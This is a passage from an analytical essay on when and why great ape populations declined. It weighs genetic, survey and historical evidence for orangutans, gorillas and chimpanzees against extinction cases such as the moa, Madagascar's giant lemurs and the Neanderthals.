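The team left out plantations and badly logged or burned forest so that the comparison would not just measure habitat loss. They knew the party size for 59 of the 77 expeditions, and 43 of those 59 had met orangutans. Their statistical models adjusted for trip length and party size, and party size made no significant difference to the result.

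Daily encounters with orangutans fell an estimated sixfold between 1850 and 2005, though the uncertainty in the trend allows for anything from about 2.5-fold to 17-fold. The chance of meeting any orangutans also seemed to fall, but that result was not statistically significant.

Some of this could be because orangutans have become shyer. Wallace's and Beccari's descriptions suggest that orangutans were less likely to flee from people in their time. Orangutans also seem easier to see today in places where nobody has hunted them for many years, such as the Kinabatangan, though Meijaard and colleagues have no measurements to support this impression.

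They doubt that shyness explains the whole fall. Orangutans spend much of their time alone, so few would see another shot and learn to avoid people. They are also large and slow, so one that a hunter has spotted is likely to die. This argument is reasonable but incomplete, because hunting could make a population shyer even if no animal learned anything. Hunters would kill the bold ones first, and the cautious ones would survive to breed. But a threefold fall remains even when survey methods match, and shyness could explain all of it only if an orangutan were a third as likely to be seen as in Wallace's time. That effect seems too large for shyness alone, so numbers probably fell as well.

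Hunting is the best explanation for a fall in orangutan numbers where forests were still largely intact. Meijaard and colleagues found no documented epidemics in wild orangutans, and the older and newer surveys both concentrated on coastal lowlands. Hardly anyone lived in the swamp forests there until the nineteenth century, when the trade in timber and other forest products brought people in. Early twentieth-century travellers in southern Borneo found orangutans common along the lower rivers, where almost nobody lived, and rare farther inland, where there were more people, as one would expect if people were the main danger.

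It is harder to show that the decline began before 1900. Meijaard and colleagues say that encounters were falling long before large-scale deforestation, but their trend line assumes a constant rate of decline. The fall of about 45% that it implies between 1850 and 1900 results from that assumption. They had too few records from 1900 to about 1970 to test whether the decline sped up.

The travellers' reports also suggest that any early collapse was incomplete. Explorers reportedly saw 35 orangutans in one day in 1912 along the Kinabatangan, the river where Goossens and colleagues later found signs of a population crash. A single exceptional day is weak evidence, and the animals may have gathered at fruiting trees. Still, the sighting suggests that much of the decline there came after 1912, even if it began earlier.

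### Cross River gorillas

The best genetic evidence of a recent decline before 1900 in Africa comes from the Cross River gorillas of Nigeria and Cameroon. Thalmann and colleagues estimated that their effective population size fell about 60-fold, beginning around 320 years ago (95% interval 200 to 2,825 years). They also estimated that these gorillas stopped exchanging genes with western lowland gorillas about 420 years ago, though the interval reaches back more than 16,000 years.

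The model's prior ruled out any decline starting in the last 200 years, and the best estimate is close to that limit. This could mean that the decline began more recently than the model allowed, but the estimate also fits a decline that began around 1700.

The 60-fold figure is uncertain for a similar reason. The prior allowed the population to shrink by any factor up to 100, and the 95% interval runs from about 4 to 100. The data support a decline but barely constrain its size. A 60-fold fall to the estimated present size of 271 would mean an earlier effective size of about 16,000. That is nearly three-quarters of the estimate for western lowland gorillas, which live across a far larger area, so a smaller decline seems more plausible.

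Later work with whole genomes supports a recent bottleneck. Alvarez-Estape, Pawar and colleagues (*Past Connectivity but Recent Inbreeding in Cross River Gorillas*, 2023) obtained genomes of 25 Cross River gorillas from single hairs left in nests. They used the program GONE, which estimates recent population size from how often variants at different places in the genome occur together. Chance creates more of these associations in a small population. The program found a strong recent bottleneck without relying on the prior that Thalmann and colleagues had used.

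Alvarez-Estape and colleagues also measured long stretches of DNA in which an animal's two copies were identical, which happens when its parents were related. Recombination breaks up such stretches over time, so longer ones indicate more recent inbreeding. The team estimated the age of a stretch in generations by dividing 100 by twice its length in millions of DNA letters. By this estimate, stretches of 5 to 10 million letters were 5 to 10 generations old, or about 100 to 200 years.

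This date is not fully independent evidence, because the formula converts any stretch between 5 and 10 million letters long into 5 to 10 generations, whatever the population. The team also found stretches longer than 10 million letters, which point to inbreeding within the last century. The long stretches cannot show when gorilla numbers first began to fall, because inbreeding becomes common only after a population is already small or divided.

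The spread of firearms fits a decline that began in the eighteenth or nineteenth century. Thalmann and colleagues report that firearms reached the region in the eighteenth century and became more common and more effective from the middle of the nineteenth. Human population density then grew tenfold between 1900 and 2000. Guns may have started the decline and population growth may have made it worse, but the genetic evidence fits almost as well with most of the decline happening after 1900.

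### Did apes recover when people left the forest?

If human pressure was already reducing African apes, their numbers might have risen when people abandoned much of the Congo forest after 400 CE, and again when they abandoned parts of it during the nineteenth century. There is no direct evidence of either rise, because nobody counted apes at the time and none of the gorilla studies described above tested for one.

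Some of those studies could not have detected a recovery. The gorilla PSMC curves end about 10,000 years ago. Thalmann and colleagues' model of Cross River gorillas assumes a constant population until the bottleneck begins, so it cannot show an earlier recovery. GONE is more promising because it works well for roughly the last 200 generations, or nearly 4,000 years for gorillas. But Alvarez-Estape and colleagues, who used it, were mainly interested in the recent bottleneck, and most of their new genomes came from the Cross River region, on the edge of the forests that people had abandoned.

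A recovery is biologically plausible. Under protection, the mountain gorillas of the Virunga volcanoes more than doubled in about thirty years, so the centuries after 400 CE were long enough for a large increase. Gorillas also eat many of the leafy plants that grow in old clearings. But if the earlier farmers had killed few apes, their departure would have led to little recovery.

Researchers could use genomes from gorillas and chimpanzees in the central Congo Basin to look for a rise. *Ghost admixture in eastern gorillas* recommends more work on historical specimens, which would help show how much variation gorillas have lost in recent centuries. Museum collections, including those used to study Grauer's gorillas, mostly don't go back to 400 CE, but they could provide a baseline close to 1900.

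### How much of the decline came before industry?

Borneo's orangutans had probably lost a meaningful share of their numbers by 1890. Both genetic studies suggest that the decline more likely than not began before then, and orangutans had already disappeared from some suitable forests when naturalists first recorded their range in the nineteenth century. Hunting could have caused this without much forest clearing, because orangutans breed too slowly to withstand even light hunting for long.

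The orangutan evidence could fit a decline before 1900 of any size from small to several-fold. It does not fit a nearly complete collapse, because collectors were still finding orangutans in large numbers in the 1890s, and Borneo still had well over 100,000 a century later. A decline before 1900 is also plausible for Cross River gorillas, but its size is unknown. These studies provide no comparable estimate for chimpanzees, bonobos or the other gorillas, so the late-decline proposition could still be true for most African apes.

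The proposition is probably wrong about when the decline began in Borneo, though it may be right about when it became steepest. An early decline would still fit the idea that danger grows with the scale of human expansion, since blowguns, iron and guns all let each hunter take more animals. But it would not have required an industrial economy or a large human population, since Borneo was still thinly settled in the 1930s.

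## How steep has the decline been since 1900, and what does it follow?

Most ape populations surveyed since about 1980 have shrunk by 2% to 7% a year, and Côte d'Ivoire's chimpanzees have declined even faster. Nobody can calculate similar rates for the first half of the twentieth century, before large surveys began, and the usual population figure for chimpanzees in 1900 is a guess.

### The million chimpanzees of 1900

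Sources disagree about how many apes there were and when. *Human-Borne Pathogens* gives about 1 million for the early twentieth century. A primatologist quoted in Animal People's *Endangered great apes seek life, liberty, and the pursuit of happiness* gave two million. *Out of Africa*, from the American environmental group NRDC, also gives two million, for 1900, and adds that probably fewer than 200,000 were left by the mid-1970s. The New European gives up to 1.2 million for the mid-1990s. The chimpanzee organisation Friends of Washoe says there were "several million" only fifty years ago, citing a 1994 book.

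These figures cannot all be right. Current estimates are still around 200,000 or higher, so if NRDC's numbers are correct, chimpanzees lost nine-tenths of their population before 1975 and almost none afterwards. The New European's figure is six times what specialists had estimated a decade earlier.

No survey exists from around 1900, so none of these writers cites one. Data were still poor in the late 1980s, as the US government found when it considered listing wild chimpanzees as endangered. The US Fish and Wildlife Service's *Endangered Status for Chimpanzee and Pygmy Chimpanzee* (1990) relied heavily on a 1987 report by the primatologist Geza Teleki, which acknowledged that data were limited for some areas. Officials also cabled US embassies in 22 countries that had, or once had, wild chimpanzees. Fourteen replied, and eight of those had no data.

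The figure for 1900 may have come from multiplying an assumed density by an assumed area of habitat, which can produce widely different totals. Three million square kilometres would hold 300,000 chimpanzees at a density of one per ten square kilometres, and 1.8 million at six per ten.

A fall from 1 million in 1900 to today's estimates would be an average loss of 1.0% to 1.5% a year. A fall from 2 million would be 1.6% to 2.0% a year. These averages cover about 120 years, so they cannot show when the decline was steepest.

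### Surveys since 1980

Surveys cover periods of different lengths, so the losses are easier to compare as yearly rates. If a share *s* of the population is left after *t* years, the yearly loss is 1 − *s*^(1/*t*). An 80% loss over 24 years leaves one-fifth of the population, so the yearly loss is about 6.5%. Dividing 80 by 24 gives only 3.3%, because it measures each year's loss against the original population instead of the animals still alive.

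The first large decline measured in central Africa was in Gabon. *Catastrophic ape decline in western equatorial Africa* (Walsh, Abernethy and colleagues, 2003) compared surveys from 1998–2002 with the national survey of 1981–1983. The later teams walked about 5,000 km and counted groups of nests, combining those of gorillas and chimpanzees because they are hard to tell apart.

Because the two sets of surveys covered different places, the researchers estimated how nest numbers in each period varied with distance from Gabon's four main towns and from known human Ebola outbreaks. They used those estimates to predict nest numbers across the whole country. The predicted total fell by 56% between 1983 and 2000 (95% interval 35% to 70%), or 4.7% a year (range 2.5% to 6.8%).

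The 56% figure includes an adjustment for changes in the size of nest groups, and without it the fall is 46%. But the later teams mostly visited forests they expected to be rich in large mammals, and they finished before an Ebola epidemic had run its course. Both would make the measured decline too small. Walsh and colleagues inferred a decline in the neighbouring Republic of the Congo from its denser rural population, faster deforestation and Ebola deaths, but did not measure it.

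In 2018, Samantha Strindberg and colleagues published a wider study, using surveys from 59 sites in five countries between 2003 and 2013. They estimated that western lowland gorillas were declining by 2.7% a year, but found no statistically significant decline in the chimpanzees in the same forests.

They also estimated that there were about 362,000 gorillas, more than three times a widely cited figure of 110,000 from 1995. The difference was due to better data, not population growth. The older figure came from assuming a moderate density in all forest, whereas the new one used far more fieldwork. Published totals for chimpanzees also rose, from about 200,000 in the 1980s to nearly 300,000 in 2003, because researchers had surveyed more places. Subtracting one published total from another is therefore a poor way to measure a decline.

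The usual estimate is that western chimpanzees declined by 80% in 24 years. Kühl, Sop and colleagues (2017), in *The Critically Endangered western chimpanzee declines by 80%*, compared nest counts from 20 sites, each surveyed twice between 1990 and 2014. They calculated a yearly rate of change for each site and averaged the rates, giving more weight to sites with more chimpanzees. One model gave a loss of 6.0% a year and another gave 7.1%. The average of the two, about 6.5% a year, compounds to an 80% loss over 24 years.

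This estimate is much less certain than the paper's title suggests. The 95% interval for the first model runs from almost zero to 35% a year. The interval is probably so wide mainly because of the Fouta Djallon highlands in Guinea, which have about 17,700 of the roughly 25,000 chimpanzees at the 20 sites and showed no significant trend. The researchers calculated the interval by repeatedly picking sites at random, so the estimate would vary greatly with how often they picked Fouta Djallon.

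The averaging can also exaggerate the total loss. Suppose 70 of 100 chimpanzees live in a stable forest, and the other 30 live in forests that lose 20% of their chimpanzees a year. The whole population loses 6% in the first year, and at that rate 77% would be gone after 24 years. But the 70 in the stable forest would still be there, so the real loss would be about 30%. If the Fouta Djallon population was stable, the subspecies as a whole probably lost much less than 80%. However, the earlier survey there covered only 62 km, so it could easily have missed a moderate decline.

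Population totals raise the same doubt about the 80%. Kühl and colleagues estimated that about 35,000 western chimpanzees were left, so an 80% decline would mean there were about 177,000 in 1990. But Grist reports that scientists who counted 8,000 to 12,000 chimpanzees in Côte d'Ivoire in 1989–1990 thought these were half of all that remained. Their total of about 20,000 was almost certainly too low, since WCS now gives 52,800, but nobody has direct evidence that there were 177,000.

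The evidence for a collapse in Côte d'Ivoire itself is stronger. Researchers repeated the national survey in 2007 and estimated that only 800 to 1,200 chimpanzees were left, a loss of about 90%, or 12% to 13% a year. Many of the individual surveys covered only 9 to 12 km, but some changes were too large for this to matter much. Duékoué forest, for example, had an estimated 356 chimpanzees in 1990 and none in 2007.

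War has made Grauer's gorillas in eastern Congo hard to survey. *Status of Apes* (2014) put the population at between 2,000 and 10,000. Andrew Plumptre and colleagues estimated in 2016 that it had fallen from about 16,900 in the mid-1990s to 3,800 (95% interval 1,280 to 9,050), a loss of 77%, or about 7% a year. Militias made much of the area dangerous, so the team relied partly on records collected by rangers and local people. After further surveys, Plumptre and colleagues raised the estimate to about 6,800 in 2021. From the same starting figure, that is a loss of about 60% over 25 years, or 3.6% a year.

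On Borneo, Maria Voigt and colleagues (2018) combined orangutan nest surveys with satellite maps of land use from 1999 to 2015. The number of nests per kilometre more than halved, a loss of more than 4% a year. From their models, they estimated that the island lost about 148,500 orangutans in total.

The most recent large survey covered orangutans in Sumatra. Mongabay reported in 2026 that their numbers had fallen by nearly 20% since the previous estimate. If that took about ten years, the loss was roughly 2% a year, though some of the difference could come from changes in the surveys.

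| Population | Period | Estimated loss | Loss per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gorillas and chimpanzees in Gabon | 1983–2000 | 56% (35–70%) | 4.7% (2.5–6.8%) | Walsh and colleagues |
| Western lowland gorillas | 2005–2013 | About 20% | 2.7% | Strindberg and colleagues |
| Western chimpanzees | 1990–2014 | 80%, possibly far too high | 6.5% | Kühl and colleagues |
| Chimpanzees in Côte d'Ivoire | 1990–2007 | About 90% | 12–13% | Grist |
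| Grauer's gorillas | Mid-1990s to about 2015 or 2020 | 77%, later revised to about 60% | 7%, later revised to 3.6% | Plumptre and colleagues |
| Bornean orangutans | 1999–2015 | More than half | More than 4% | Voigt and colleagues |
| Sumatran orangutans | About a decade, to 2021–2023 | Nearly 20% | About 2% | Mongabay |

### Grauer's gorillas in museums

Museum specimens provide some evidence from before the surveys. Van der Valk, Sandoval-Castellanos and colleagues (2018), in *Significant loss of mitochondrial diversity within the last century*, compared mitochondrial DNA from Grauer's gorillas collected between 1910 and 1980 with that of living ones, mostly sampled from dung in 2014. Mitochondrial DNA is a small part of the genome that animals inherit only from their mothers. Its effective population size is about a quarter of that for the rest of the genome, so chance removes variants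 from it faster, and a loss can become visible within a few generations.

The researchers found 20 haplotypes, or distinct versions of the mitochondrial genome, in the 68 museum gorillas and 11 in the modern sample of about 36. The difference remained when they repeatedly drew equally small samples from each group, so the larger number of museum specimens did not explain it.

Most of the lost haplotypes came from populations that no longer exist. Thirty-one of the museum gorillas came from outside the present range, and the northernmost and southernmost of these populations had eight unique haplotypes between them. Within the present range, genetic diversity has not changed significantly, although fewer gorillas live there now.

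The specimens also help to date these local extinctions. Gorillas still lived in those places when collectors visited, so the populations must have died out after 1910, and in many cases probably after 1950, the median collection date. But they may have been shrinking before then, since surveys in the 1950s already described the gorillas' habitat as badly fragmented.

The team also tried to estimate how far the number of breeding females had fallen over the last 110 years. Only 62% of the best-fitting simulations showed a decline, which is weak support for one. The average decline was 4.5-fold, but the interval ran from a threefold increase to a 16-fold decline.

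DNA evidence suggests that Grauer's gorillas increased in number between about 7,500 and 2,500 years ago, as forest expanded in central Africa. It shows no sign of an early collapse caused by farmers, though divisions between gorilla populations may have distorted the result.

### Did the decline speed up?

The decline in Gabon was probably slower before 1983. If the country's apes had been declining by 4.7% a year since 1900, there would have been 54 times as many in 1900 as in 1983. Tutin and Fernandez estimated that Gabon had about 99,000 gorillas and chimpanzees in the early 1980s, which would mean more than 5 million in 1900, or 20 per square kilometre. No survey has found such a high density across an area that large.

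At the lowest rate in the 95% interval, 2.5% a year, the population in 1900 would have been about 800,000, or three per square kilometre. That density is high for a whole country but not impossible, so the decline probably sped up during the twentieth century.

In Côte d'Ivoire, the rapid decline may have begun well before the first national survey. Hance (2008), in *Côte d'Ivoire's endangered chimp population falls 99% since 1960*, reports an estimate of 100,000 chimpanzees for 1960. A fall from 100,000 to about 10,000 by 1990 would be a loss of more than 7% a year. But nobody had surveyed the country by 1960, so this rate is much less reliable than the one for 1990 to 2007.

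The evidence for a late decline is therefore stronger in central Africa than in Asia. Gabon's apes were still numerous in the early 1980s, and then their numbers fell by about half in less than twenty years. This does not rule out losses before 1900, but they could not have continued at a similar rate for long.

### Towns, roads and hunting

Gabon lost half its apes while it still had about 80% of its original forest, which makes it a useful place to examine the causes. Distance from the nearest main town explained 61% of the variation in how often surveyors found groups of nests. Walsh and colleagues mainly blame commercial hunting along the new logging roads. Hunters also used the logging companies' vehicles and sent meat to towns, some of them hundreds of kilometres away.

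Demand for wild meat did not simply rise with income. In remote villages, wild meat cost about a third as much as chicken, beef or fish. In Libreville, the capital, it cost 50% more than those meats, and people ate it on only about 2% of days. Of 98 people interviewed there, 41 named gorilla as a meat they did not eat. Walsh and colleagues think that most urban consumption had moved to smaller towns, and that few hunters were responding to demand for ape meat in particular. Apes were probably at risk because hunters looking for other animals shot them too.

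Some apes had little or no contact with people until very recently. In Scientific American's *Great Apes' Biggest Threat Is Human Activity, Not Habitat Loss*, Hjalmar Kühl recalls that chimpanzees deep in the forest of the Republic of the Congo came closer to watch him in 2003, as if they had never seen a human. He says such encounters are now "basically impossible" at most field sites.

Voigt and colleagues found a similar problem on Borneo. Land clearing caused the fastest local declines, but most of the orangutans lost had lived in primary or selectively logged forest. Since these forests were still standing, hunting is a likely reason for much of the loss.

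In Côte d'Ivoire, the forest disappeared. Kühl and colleagues blame rapid population growth, migration from the Sahel, and farming of coffee, cacao and oil palm, along with hunting. Grist reports that the country's human population grew by 50% after 1990, while chimpanzee numbers fell by 90%. If chimpanzee numbers had fallen in inverse proportion to human growth, the loss would have been only a third, so people's activities and where they took place mattered more than the number of people.

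National income predicts ape declines even less reliably. Congo had become much poorer by the time it lost most of the Grauer's gorillas in its east, while Borneo lost orangutans as Indonesia became richer.

### The Africa-wide model

The Africa-wide study that found human activity to be a better predictor of ape numbers than forest cover was by Isabel Ordaz-Németh and colleagues (2021). They used data from 156 sites with apes and 134 without. Their model included seven factors:

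- rainfall
- elevation
- the area of intact habitat
- the human footprint, which combines population density, roads, other infrastructure and light pollution
- national GDP
- corruption
- local taboos against eating apes

The human footprint had the strongest relationship with ape numbers, even where large areas of forest remained. Countries with larger economies or more corruption also tended to have fewer apes. The researchers used these relationships to predict ape numbers in places that nobody had surveyed.

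This is good evidence about where apes live now, but it cannot prove what caused their numbers to fall. Suppose a crowded district has no apes and a nearly empty one has many. The model would give the same result whether the apes disappeared from the crowded district as its population grew, hunters wiped them out centuries earlier when few people lived there, or farmers settled in dry, open country where apes had always been scarce.

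Cause and effect can also run in the opposite direction. If a government creates a park because a forest has many apes, and then keeps roads out, the apes are partly the reason for the small human footprint.

The result for GDP is especially hard to interpret. Every site in a country has the same national GDP, so the 290 sites provide only about twenty separate values. Countries with larger economies also differ from the others in population, history, climate and law, so a GDP effect could come from something else they share.

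Walsh and colleagues' study comes closer to a test over time because it covers two periods. Apes were already scarcer near towns in the early 1980s, and by 2000 healthy populations remained only in very remote areas, as one would expect if hunters were moving outward from the towns. A stronger test would repeatedly survey the same forests before and after roads reached them, and compare them with similar forests that remained inaccessible.

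Human population density alone cannot predict what happens to apes, because taboos against hunting them also matter. In Fouta Djallon, the Fulani traditionally regard chimpanzees as the ancestors of humans and do not kill or eat them. This is probably one reason the region still has the largest population of western chimpanzees. Scientific American reports that Uganda and Guinea were outliers in the Africa-wide data, partly because local customs forbid hunting apes. Human numbers cannot explain this difference, nor can the cognitive gap between humans and apes, since it is the same everywhere. But Kühl and colleagues warn that such taboos are weakening as traditions change, people move and other game runs out.

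### Disease, war and protection

Disease can destroy ape populations far from any growing economy. Walsh and colleagues attribute a fall of about 99% in the ape population of Gabon's nearly roadless Minkébé forest to Ebola. *Recovery Potential of a Western Lowland Gorilla Population* reports that the number of known gorillas at Lokoué, in the Republic of the Congo, fell from 377 to 38 after an outbreak. War can also kill apes while an economy is shrinking. In Kahuzi-Biega National Park, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, an estimated half of the closely monitored Grauer's gorillas died in 1999. The Virunga mountain gorillas, by contrast, recovered in one of the most densely settled rural areas in Africa. Intensive protection helped, as did tourism, which according to Mitani and colleagues gave both sides in Rwanda's civil war a reason to leave the gorillas alone.

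## What happened to other species when modern humans arrived?

Even small human populations without industry have wiped out large animals. At most a few thousand people exterminated New Zealand's moa. But large animal populations did not collapse everywhere people went. Madagascar's giant lemurs may have survived beside hunters for thousands of years, and Africa kept most of its large mammals. The differences between these places help explain how apes lasted so long beside people.

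### Genomes of 139 large mammals

Many of the largest land animals died out in the last 50,000 years. Bergman and colleagues studied how the surviving species fared, since these might have become more common once their competitors had gone. They ran PSMC on the genomes of 139 living species of megafauna. The term usually means land animals of at least about 44 kg, but they included species as small as 22 kg so that Australia would be represented.

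The long-term trend was clearly downward in 126 of the 139 species, and larger species had declined more steeply. Only the springbok, an African antelope, showed an increase, and it was not statistically significant. The researchers also fitted a line with one bend to all the population curves together, and the bend came between 48,000 and 52,000 years ago. The line falls by about 3% between 1 million and 50,000 years ago, and by about 89% after that. The later fall averages less than 0.005% a year, though PSMC would show a series of fast local collapses as the same gradual decline.

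The team then tested whether climate could explain the fall. They fitted models to the period from 742,000 to 100,000 years ago and used them to predict later population sizes from temperature and rainfall. The best model did well from 100,000 to 75,000 years ago. After that it predicted too many animals, and the error grew towards the present.

In a second test, they compared 32 models of the whole 742,000 years. Twelve used climate alone, four used human arrival alone and sixteen used both. They scored each model on how well it predicted data left out of the fitting. The best-scoring model used human arrival alone. Adding climate improved the fit but worsened predictions of the left-out data, which is a sign of overfitting.

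In the best-performing model, populations fall slowly after people arrive and then faster. Bergman and colleagues think this reflects people gradually filling each region, which would fit the idea that danger grows with the scale of human expansion. But the model uses only arrival dates, with no separate estimates of how many people there were or what weapons they had, so it cannot show which of these sped up the decline.

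### How far to trust the worldwide result

The comparison put the climate models at some disadvantage. The temperature data came from an Antarctic ice core and the rainfall data were a global average, so neither could show when the forests of the Congo Basin shrank or broke up. The team also compared the models over windows of 25,000 years, which are too long to show short events such as the Younger Dryas, a cold spell from 12,900 to 11,300 years ago. Bergman and colleagues acknowledge that finer climate data might do better. The climate models also perform worst in the last 25,000 years, and PSMC provides little information about the later part of that period.

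Population structure is another problem, because a population that splits into isolated groups can look as if it shrank. Bergman and colleagues reply that species with such different habitats and ways of moving would not all have split up at the same time. This is a good argument against structure as the whole explanation, but the apparent declines began at different times in different parts of the world, from 76,000 to 32,000 years ago, and a cooling climate could have divided many populations over that period. If cooling was the cause, earlier ice ages should have left similar traces, but Bergman and colleagues did not find them.

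The human explanation fits the Americas poorly because declines there sped up before the accepted date of human arrival. Even the fossil footprints at White Sands in New Mexico, which some researchers date to between 23,000 and 21,000 years ago, are about 9,000 years younger than the most recent point at which a regional decline sped up. Bergman and colleagues suggest that cooling started the American decline and people later prevented a recovery, or that people arrived earlier than archaeologists think. The first suggestion gives climate a larger role than the worldwide model does.

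Modern humans originated in Africa, so instead of an arrival date the team used the period when *Homo sapiens* became established across sub-Saharan Africa, which is much harder to date than a first landing. African and Eurasian species had already been declining slightly before modern humans spread, possibly because of older kinds of human or increasingly severe ice ages.

Great apes are heavy enough to count as megafauna, but the main article does not discuss any of them by name. The university's press release, *People, not the climate, found to have caused the decline of the giant mammals* (2023), lists the eastern gorilla among the mammals that declined most. The 89% figure is the trend across all 139 species, so it is not an estimate for gorillas, let alone for chimpanzees, bonobos or orangutans.

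The eastern gorilla also fits the worldwide timing poorly, because its decline seems to have begun around 200,000 years ago, long before the global decline. Van der Valk and colleagues propose that, within the last 50,000 years, the cold of the last ice age shrank the forests and reduced both gorilla species. Bergman and colleagues' result makes it more likely that people harmed large animals in general, but it is only weak evidence that people caused the early decline of gorillas.

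### New Zealand's moa

New Zealand provides the clearest test, because people arrived so recently that researchers can date both the arrival and the extinctions to within decades. Its nine species of moa were large, flightless birds that lived long and laid few eggs. Giant eagles hunted them, but the moa had no experience of people.

Richard Holdaway and colleagues dated the extinction of New Zealand's moa in *An extremely low-density human population exterminated New Zealand moa* (2014). They estimated when hunting began from 93 radiocarbon dates on moa eggshell from early settlements in the eastern South Island, all occupied after a volcanic eruption in about 1314. They estimated when moa died out from 270 dates on moa remains from places where people had not lived. Moa disappeared from the eastern lowlands 70 to 80 years after the first sign of hunting, and from the mountains about 20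 years later, around 1425.

*New Zealand's moa were exterminated by an extremely low-density human population* (University of Otago, 2014) estimates that fewer than 1,500 people lived in New Zealand during the peak of moa hunting, and perhaps 2,500 when the last birds died. The estimate starts with about 400 settlers, a figure based on genetic evidence, and applies plausible growth rates. A population of 2,500 is about one person per 100 square kilometres, a tenth of the density assumed earlier for hunter-gatherers in the Congo forest.

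Other researchers think the extinction took longer. *Vital evidence*, a study of radiocarbon dating in New Zealand, cites research that places the first settlement in the mid to late thirteenth century and the loss of the North Island's moa by the mid-fifteenth. The University of Adelaide's *Human settlement key to extinction of New Zealand's iconic moa* (2025) puts the extinction 100 to 300 years after people arrived. A slower extinction would have given the human population more time to grow, but it was not large by any estimate.

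Hunting did not need to be intense to wipe out the moa. Tomlinson, Lomolino and colleagues simulated six moa species in *Was extinction of New Zealand's avian megafauna an unavoidable consequence of human arrival?* and checked the results against fossils. In the simulations that matched the fossils, people took only 4% to 6% of the birds and 2.5% to 12% of the eggs each year. Moa survived in the simulations only if people took no more than 1% of the birds a year and left at least half the country unhunted. If there were 150,000 moa, close to a figure Holdaway and Chris Jacomb used in 2000, 5% would be 7,500 birds a year, or five for each of 1,500 people.

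Holdaway and Jacomb conclude that a small human population is no longer an argument against human involvement in extinctions elsewhere. This seems right, but it doesn't follow that small populations usually cause extinctions. The moa were unusually vulnerable because they could not fly, nested on the ground and had no refuge that people could not eventually reach. The settlers also came from a farming society with ocean-going canoes, not a band of foragers, and they burned large areas of forest and brought dogs and rats.

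The same thing happened on many other islands. *Undiscovered bird extinctions obscure the true magnitude of human-driven extinction waves* estimates how fast bird species have died out since the late Pleistocene. The highest rate so far, about 80 times the natural level, came around 1300 CE, when people first settled the islands of the eastern Pacific, centuries before industrialization.

### Madagascar's giant lemurs

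Lemurs are primates, and Madagascar used to have some very large ones. The biggest, *Archaeoindris*, was the size of a gorilla (Hixon, Douglass and colleagues, 2021, *Late Holocene spread of pastoralism coincides with endemic megafaunal extinction on Madagascar*). The giant lemurs died out along with the island's elephant birds, pygmy hippos and giant tortoises. Today Madagascar has no native land animal heavier than 10 kg.

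*Patterns of late Holocene and historical extinctions on Madagascar* (Godfrey, Klukkert and colleagues, 2025) reviews the evidence on when the island's extinct animals collapsed in number. One method looks for the date when the ratio of dated bones from extinct species to those from surviving species changed most. It puts the collapse between about 1,250 and 1,050 years ago. Small numbers survived much longer, and European visitors in the seventeenth century left what seem to be eyewitness accounts of a giant lemur and of elephant birds.

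If people had lived there for thousands of years before the collapse, their arrival did not cause it. But the evidence that they arrived that early is disputed.

| Evidence from Madagascar | Approximate date | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Cut marks on elephant bird bones | More than 10,000 years ago | Natural damage or careless excavation could have made the marks |
| Stone tools at Lakaton'i Anja, a rock shelter in the north | More than 4,000 years ago | Luminescence and radiocarbon dates disagree |
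| Chop marks on hippo bones in the south-west | 3,500 and 1,600 years ago | Critics blamed excavation damage before similar marks turned up in a recent dig |
| Ancestors of today's Malagasy arrive from Asia and Africa | More than 2,000 and about 1,500 years ago | Genes cannot reveal earlier people who left no descendants |
| First farming villages, with iron tools and cattle | 1,300 years ago | Little dispute |

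Godfrey and colleagues favour the subsistence shift hypothesis, which holds that the early foragers were too few to do much harm and that large animal populations collapsed when people took up farming and herding. Villagers cleared and burned forest to grow crops and feed cattle, and their population grew. They may also have hunted more recklessly because, unlike foragers, they could live off their cattle if the wild animals ran out.

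A cave at Anjohibe, in the north-west, provides some of the best evidence for this. Carbon isotopes in its stalagmites record the surrounding vegetation, and oxygen isotopes record rainfall. Between about 1,100 and 1,000 years ago, grass replaced most of the woodland, while rainfall hardly changed. In the south-west, the driest part of the island, a severe drought had already reduced the populations of many species. But they had survived similar or worse droughts before, so Godfrey and colleagues think farmers and herders prevented them from recovering.

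The case against early hunting is weaker than the case that farmers did damage. Godfrey and colleagues use the chopped hippo bones to argue that foragers hunted large animals in the south-west for thousands of years. *Cutmarked bone of drought-tolerant extinct megafauna deposited with traces of fire* (Hixon, Domic and colleagues, 2022) reports an excavation that strengthened this argument but did not document multiple millennia of such hunting. If people arrived only about 1,600 years ago, as some archaeologists believe, the collapse followed within a few centuries, and Madagascar looks much more like New Zealand.

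Hixon, Douglass and colleagues take a middle position and assume that people were on the island 2,000 to 1,600 years ago. That would still leave several centuries of coexistence before the collapse. It would also fit the small number of butchered bones from before about 1,200 years ago, if there were very few hunters.

Madagascar therefore gives some support to the idea that the scale of human expansion matters more than people's presence. If the early dates are right, people with the same inborn capacities did little damage as foragers and a great deal as farmers. Godfrey and colleagues add that on islands such as Flores and Timor, which people reached in the Pleistocene, extinctions also show little connection with people's arrival. But Madagascar doesn't support the claim that apes were safe until the twentieth century. Its farmers had iron tools and cattle but no industry, and most of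 its large animals were gone by about 700 years ago.

### Neanderthals

Neanderthals lived in Europe and western and central Asia for hundreds of thousands of years. Their brains were as large as those of people today, though longer and lower. They controlled fire, hunted large animals and made glue from birch bark. Researchers disagree about whether their inborn abilities differed from ours at all. Neanderthals disappeared even though any cognitive gap between them and modern humans was tiny compared with the one between humans and apes.

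In 2014, Thomas Higham and colleagues used radiocarbon dates from sites across Europe to estimate that Neanderthals died out between about 41,000 and 39,000 years ago. They also estimated that Neanderthals and modern humans overlapped in Europe for 2,600 to 5,400 years. Later discoveries suggest that some modern humans arrived earlier, so the overlap may have been longer.

Liming Li, Joshua Akey and colleagues estimated in 2024 that Neanderthals had an effective population size of only about 2,400. Some early groups of modern humans in Europe were also very small. One such group, which lived at Ranis in Germany around 45,000 years ago, left no known descendants, so a modern mind did not guarantee survival.

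One explanation for the Neanderthals' disappearance is competition for food. In 2020, Axel Timmermann simulated Neanderthal and modern human populations with changing climate, interbreeding and competition. The Neanderthals died out at a realistic time only when modern humans were considerably better at getting food. Abrupt climate changes were not enough. But the simulation does not show where this advantage came from, since better clothing, wider trading networks or larger groups would have the same effect as a difference in inborn ability.

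Modern humans may also have absorbed the Neanderthals through interbreeding. People of non-African descent get 1% to 2% of their DNA from Neanderthals, and Leonardo Iasi and colleagues estimated in 2024 that modern humans acquired most of it over about 7,000 years, starting around 50,500 years ago. Andrea Amadei and colleagues calculated in 2025 that repeated small migrations of modern humans could have replaced nearly all Neanderthal DNA within 10,000 to 30,000 years, even if neither group had an advantage. That is longer than the two groups are known to have overlapped in Europe. The genomes of late Neanderthals also show little sign of recent modern human ancestry, whereas gradual absorption should have left plenty in at least some groups.

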